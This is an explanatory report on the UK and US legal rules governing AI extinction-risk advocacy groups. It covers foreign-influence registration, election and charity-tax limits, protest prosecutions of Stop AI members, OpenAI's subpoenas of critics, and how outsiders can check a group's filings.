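Under the Home Office's *Guidance on the Political Influence Tier*, an organisation must register if it has an arrangement with a foreign power, that power directs it to carry out political influence activity, and no exemption applies. According to the Home Office's *FIRS general factsheet*, these activities include contacting MPs, ministers or election candidates, and communicating publicly without making clear which state is behind the message. The organisation must register within 28 days of making the arrangement.

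Under the UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, "if there is no direction there is no registration requirement", according to University of Cambridge guidance. A request can still count as a direction if a power imbalance creates an expectation of compliance, according to VinciWorks' *The UK’s Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is live*. For example, a British group should probably register if a foreign ministry funds its research and, shortly before deciding whether to renew the grant, asks it to press MPs for a treaty. Failing to register when required can bring up to two years in prison. Stricter rules apply to any activity directed by a state on a special list, which contained Iran and Russia when the scheme began.

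British election law is also less strict about foreign donors than American law. American foundations and 501(c)(4)s are not permissible donors to a non-party campaigner, but this rule covers only money given specifically for regulated campaigning. A British company would have to return £50,000 that an American affiliate gave for a pledge campaign, but it could keep the same sum given for general work and later decide to spend some of it on the pledge. British law has no equivalent of the American ban on foreigners taking part in such spending decisions.

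These are the rules in force in December 2026, though the Representation of the People Bill could still change them.

### A $1 million gift from London

Suppose a British campaign company sends $1 million to its American affiliate, a 501(c)(4). The British company's chief executive is British, has no green card and sits on both boards. The affiliate wants to lobby for a treaty against superintelligence and run advertisements about Senate candidates. The gift itself is lawful if it serves the British company's objects.

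| Activity | May the British money pay? | May the chief executive decide? | Main registration or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking senators to support a treaty | Yes | Yes | Lobbying Disclosure Act |
| Advertising about extinction risk that names no candidate | Yes | Yes | FARA, unless exempt |
| A television advertisement naming a senator within 60 days of the senator's election | No | No | FEC, above $10,000 a year |
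| An advertisement asking people to vote for a candidate | No | No | FEC, once spending passes its reporting threshold |
| A grant to a super PAC | No | No | The super PAC names the affiliate as donor |

The affiliate should register its lobbying before relying on the FARA exemption, and name the British company as a foreign funder. It would lose the exemption if the British government were the main beneficiary of the lobbying, for example because ministers had asked the company to promote a treaty they had drafted.

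The affiliate needs money from Americans or green-card holders to pay for the candidate advertisements. If it raises $400,000 from them, it should keep that money in a separate account. A committee of directors who are US citizens or green-card holders should choose the candidates, set the budget and approve the scripts. The chief executive should stay out of these discussions, in person and by email, because even informal advice could count as taking part.

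The British company also must not replace money the affiliate has spent on the election. Anthropic's restricted gifts to Public First Action could lawfully free other donors' money for election work, but a foreign gift with the same effect would be riskier because the ban covers indirect spending. If $300,000 of the British money paid for candidate advertisements, the civil penalty for a knowing breach could be up to $600,000. American staff who knowingly gave substantial help could also be liable.

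The affiliate would spend about 29% of its $1.4 million total budget on elections. That is below the 49% maximum many advisers accept for a 501(c)(4), but probably too much under the stricter test the IRS now defends.

### How an American foundation can fund a British company

An American private foundation can fund a British organisation in two ways. One is an equivalency determination, in which the foundation concludes, usually on a tax lawyer's written advice, that the organisation would qualify as a public charity if it were American. The lawyer checks the organisation's governing documents, activities and sources of income. The foundation can then treat the organisation much like an American charity and make a general grant.

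Safe AI London, the British education charity, might pass this test if enough of its income comes from the public. A company that exists to secure a ban on superintelligence would almost certainly fail, because it is an action organisation under American law. PauseAI's Dutch charitable tax status would not guarantee that it passes, since Dutch law permits activities that American charity law may not allow.

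The other way for an American foundation to fund a British organisation is expenditure responsibility, the same procedure of checks, restrictions and reports that it uses to fund an American 501(c)(4). A British campaign company must also keep the money in a separate fund. It could not use the grant to ask MPs to vote for a ban, because the IRS ruled in 1973 that lobbying a foreign legislature counts as lobbying.

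If the company spent $50,000 of the grant on lobbying MPs anyway, the foundation would have to try to recover the money and withhold further payments until the company gave assurances that this would not happen again. If the foundation did nothing, it could owe a tax of $10,000. Donor-advised funds must use one of the same two procedures to send money to a British campaign company, so an AI company employee who has put shares into such a fund cannot use it to pay for ControlAI's lobbying in London.

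## Protest, breaches of the rules and checks by outsiders

Any of these groups may hold a lawful demonstration, whatever its legal form, but the form matters when a group plans to break the law.

### Civil disobedience and tax exemption

In Revenue Ruling 75-384 (1975), the IRS denied both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) status to a nonprofit that promoted peace and disarmament. The group's main activity was sponsoring anti-war demonstrations at which it urged people to break local ordinances and disturb public order, though without violence. A charity may not have an illegal purpose, and the IRS reasoned that encouraging people to break the law works against the common good that a social welfare organisation exists to promote.

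A group that is too political to be a charity can usually be a 501(c)(4) instead, unless it mainly organises blockades. It is less clear how much lawbreaking would disqualify a group, but IRS lawyers have considered how much of its activity is illegal, how serious the offences are, and whether the group itself is responsible. PauseAI US would probably not lose its tax exemption over one sit-in that a few volunteers arranged themselves, but it might if it regularly ran training on blocking doors.

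Losing tax exemption matters less to a group with little money. Gifts are not usually taxable income, so a volunteer group that raises $20,000 and spends it all may owe no tax even without the exemption. PauseAI US has far more to lose because it pays staff out of tax-deductible gifts.

Limited liability does not protect protesters in either country from prosecution or lawsuits over their own acts, and the organisation may have to pay too. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that boycott organisers were not liable for losses from peaceful protest, but that people who authorised unlawful violence could be liable for its effects. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organisations to pay a pipeline company more than $660 million over the Standing Rock protests. The judge later cut this by about half, which still left more than a thousand times what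 PauseAI US spent in 2024.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law in protest, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). PauseAI bans violence and illegal action, and Elmore says it vets volunteers and tightly controls its message.

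Stop AI describes itself in its proposal as a non-violent civil resistance organisation and demands much more than ControlAI does. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and eventually to phase out any neural network trained with more than 10<sup>12</sup> calculations. A recent phone can do that many in about a second, so the limit would cover almost every neural network in use. Stop AI seems to confuse the total number of calculations with the number per second, since its proposal compares the limit to the speed of an IBM computer from 2011.

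Stop AI's strategy relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which found that peaceful movements usually succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part. In the US that would be about 12 million people. The research covered campaigns to overthrow governments, so it may not apply to a campaign for a new law. The group also argues that a small number of people could stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres.

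On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but the protesters refused to move, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. Officers cut the chain and cited them.

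Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the organisers, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that she hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyers wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evidence about the danger, and someone from the defence team served him with a subpoena on stage at a public event. The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. The necessity defence was always going to be difficult because it normally requires that the accused had no reasonable legal alternative, and the police had offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative a few feet away.

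It is unconfirmed whether the judge let the jury consider necessity. The jury heard from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. The judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service.

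She reported to jail in August, and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) described her case as the first of its kind. Hers was the first jail sentence after a conviction, but Reichstadter had already been held in the county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. The outcome of his case is unconfirmed.

Prosecutors may also use organisers' preparations against them. In the trial of protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge, the prosecution argued that meeting the night before, assigning roles and looking up legal justifications all showed criminal intent, and the jury seemed to agree, according to Mission Local (2026).

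Stop AI's legal form is unconfirmed. Gazetteer SF calls the group "loosely organized" and says it has struggled to gain support in San Francisco. About 20 people attended the press conference after the sentencing, where Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to city legislators. PauseAI has focused on legislators for years, and none of its campaigners has been jailed in that time.

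### Violence by people near the groups

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said that he had renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. He then disappeared, and nobody in the group had seen him by the time of Kaufmyn's trial.

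In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. The group says none of them explicitly called for violence. According to Stop AI, he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after the group told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

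Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that people who want regulation should not be confused with people who want to destroy technology. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that non-violent protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Two cases are too few to show which effect is stronger. Weiss-Blatt's argument would also apply to the AI executives who have publicly warned of extinction.

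American law would not punish a group for such warnings. The Constitution protects even speech that advocates lawbreaking, unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

### What British organisers have to do

In England and Wales, the organisers of a march must normally give the police six clear days' written notice of the date, time and route, and the name and address of an organiser. A rally that stays in one place needs no notice. The police can impose conditions on either if they reasonably expect serious disruption, including from noise. Organisers who break a condition they knew or should have known about can go to prison for up to six months.

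The Public Order Act 2023 created an offence of "locking on", with the same maximum sentence. The offence includes attaching one object to another if this could seriously disrupt an organisation, so chaining and padlocking the door of an AI company's London office would probably qualify. Carrying the padlock there for that purpose is a separate offence.

Causing a public nuisance is a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. People who only help to plan the protest can be guilty of conspiracy. In 2024 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the climate group Just Stop Oil, received a five-year sentence after speaking on an online call about blocking the M25 motorway. The Court of Appeal later reduced the sentence to four years.

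In its proposal, Stop AI names Just Stop Oil as a model and says that group's blockades won an end to new British oil and gas licences. The Labour Party had promised this before it won the 2024 election, and it is hard to know how much the blockades contributed. In September 2026 two Just Stop Oil supporters received suspended sentences for spraying paint on an Oxford library building almost three years earlier. Before the trial the judge had ruled out their defences of proportionality and belief in consent, according to Just Stop Oil (2026).

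Courts impose much heavier sentences for attacks on a company's premises. ABC News' *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory* (2026) reported that four people were each sentenced to several years in prison for what the judge called an "act of terrorism". No group campaigning on AI extinction risk is known to have organised anything similar.

A British campaign company that planned blockades would have a further problem, because its founders must confirm to Companies House that its purposes are lawful. A charity that planned blockades could expect an inquiry by the Charity Commission.

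### How an outsider can check a group

A donor, journalist or opponent can learn a good deal about most groups in an afternoon, without paying for anything.

1. Find the legal name and registration number, usually in the privacy policy or on the donation page. A number prevents confusion between bodies with similar names. PauseAI US, for example, has the federal tax number 99-0899650.
2. For a British group, search Companies House for its articles, directors, controllers and accounts, then search the charity register.
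3. For an American group, find its Form 990 on the IRS website or ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. Look at income, spending, the best-paid staff and contractors, and the schedule on lobbying and elections.
4. Search the lobbying registers, including those of any state or foreign country where the group works.
5. Search the Electoral Commission's registers or the FEC's database. On the latter, look for the group both as a spender and as a donor to super PACs.
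6. Compare the results with what the group says about itself.

Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* shows what the third step can reveal. Transformer asked about the status of a group called Digital First and learned that it was a project of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4). American Resolve's tax returns showed that more than 75% of its spending in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy. A vice president of Targeted Victory had set up American Resolve.

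The check works less well on ControlAI's British company, Secure Future Research Ltd, because its articles, latest accounts and any entry with the Electoral Commission are unconfirmed. The lobbying registers are more useful, because they record its lobbying of the US Congress and its 2025 gift of more than €110,000 to the American affiliate. The gift is the only official figure for the company's finances, but ControlAI has at least nine full-time staff, so its payroll must have been several times larger.

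Outsiders can also work out which accounts a group should have filed. PauseAI UK Ltd was formed in December 2023, so unless it changed its accounting date, it should have filed two sets of accounts with Companies House by the end of September 2026. The global PauseAI foundation has been slower to report. According to an earlier version of PauseAI's legal page, its first financial year ran until 31 December 2025, so it planned no annual report for almost two years after it was founded.

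Tax returns give more detail about the CAIS Action Fund, though the figures are old. In 2023 it received $718,870 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. It ended the year with assets of $607,985 and, since it was new, must have owed about $28,000. It had two employees, and its director's pay of $80,208 made up 58% of spending. Its president, Dan Hendrycks, took no salary. The description of its work openly mentions lobbying, but its website does not.

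The IRS received this return on 15 November 2024, but it is for 2023, so it doesn't cover the group's 2024 campaign for California's SB 1047. Returns for 2024 and 2025 should exist by now, though their figures are unconfirmed, as is any election spending reported to the FEC.

Cause IQ's entry also contains a warning that, in January 2025, the group could not "operate or solicit for charitable purposes" in California. The same entry classes the group as a "mutual benefit" body with no charity registration number, and the warning may reflect only that classification. A careful outsider would ask the group about the warning before repeating it.

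For both groups, outsiders cannot see the names of most donors, the content of briefings, informal contacts with officials or the members' reasons for setting priorities. An informal group can be even harder to check, and the fullest official record of one such group, Stop AI, is probably in San Francisco's criminal court.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

AI companies have also tried to find out who funds their critics. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a for-profit business. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can bind people outside the lawsuit.

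OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō among them. The recipients called the demands far too broad and a form of intimidation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

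OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, so OpenAI was entitled to look for conflicts of interest or links to competitors. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, that it was normal for a sheriff to serve the papers, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, the California law Encode supported.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Musk's money, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the company's restructuring, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI could have done so without demanding a critic's correspondence with journalists. Small groups also have to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, whether or not it is justified.

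The court limited some of OpenAI's other inquiries. On 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge postponed questions about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025). The judge in the main case dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). That decision did not depend on whether Musk had any link to the non-profits.

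OpenAI also filed complaints against Encode and another critic, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, according to *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits*, a reposted newsletter. Founders of the groups denied that OpenAI's billionaire rivals had funded them. It is unconfirmed which authority received the complaints and what it decided.

### Political accusations and official inquiries

Some politicians and conservative organisations accuse a few rich donors of paying to make the public afraid of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed this fear on "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including their economies and press freedom, so the gap provides almost no evidence that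 donations caused it.

The Washington Examiner made a more specific case against Encode in April 2026, suggesting that Republican legislators should be wary of its bills. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire, and several of its staff had worked for Democrats or left-leaning groups. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project gave a similar answer but does not disclose its donors, so its independence is harder to judge.

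A month later, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that Humans First, a campaign that appeals to Trump supporters, had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project with early money from Open Philanthropy. That history is relevant to supporters who thought the campaign had begun among conservatives. The article also cited an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump group, that the wider movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total includes general political giving and grants to other non-profits, so it greatly overstates spending on the AI debate.

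None of these accusations describes an offence, because it is legal to accept money from a liberal donor and to campaign in a conservative state.

Officials have mostly made requests, such as those from Senators Cruz and Cotton for foreign-agent investigations. In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the IRS to ensure tax-exempt groups do not finance political violence. The memorandum does not mention AI, but opponents of these groups could cite it after an attack like the one on Altman's home. It is unconfirmed whether any congressional committee or federal agency opened a formal inquiry into an AI extinction-risk group in 2026.

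### Who can impose which penalty

| Who | Against the organisation | Against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal courts in either country | Fines | Fines, prison, orders to stay away |
| Charity Commission | Official warnings and binding orders, but no fines | Removal or disqualification of trustees |
| Companies House | Penalties for late accounts; striking off | Action against directors who fail to file |
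| Electoral Commission | Fines of up to £20,000 | Fines; referral to the police |
| IRS | Taxes on forbidden spending; loss of exemption | Taxes on managers who approved it |
| FEC | Civil penalties, if four commissioners agree | The same |
| US Justice Department | Civil cases or prosecution over lobbying, foreign agents or election money | The same |
| State attorney general | A request that a court dissolve the corporation | A request that a court remove directors |
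| Congress | Subpoenas and hearings, but no fines | The same; referral for contempt |
| An AI company | A lawsuit, or a subpoena that a judge can enforce | The same |

A senator's letter has no legal force by itself. Federal law makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. If the IRS revokes a group's tax exemption, the group can challenge the decision in court.

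Anyone can send the IRS a complaint about a tax-exempt organisation, but confidentiality rules stop the agency from telling the complainant what it did in response. Opponents can therefore announce that they have reported a group, and the public may never learn whether the IRS took the complaint seriously.
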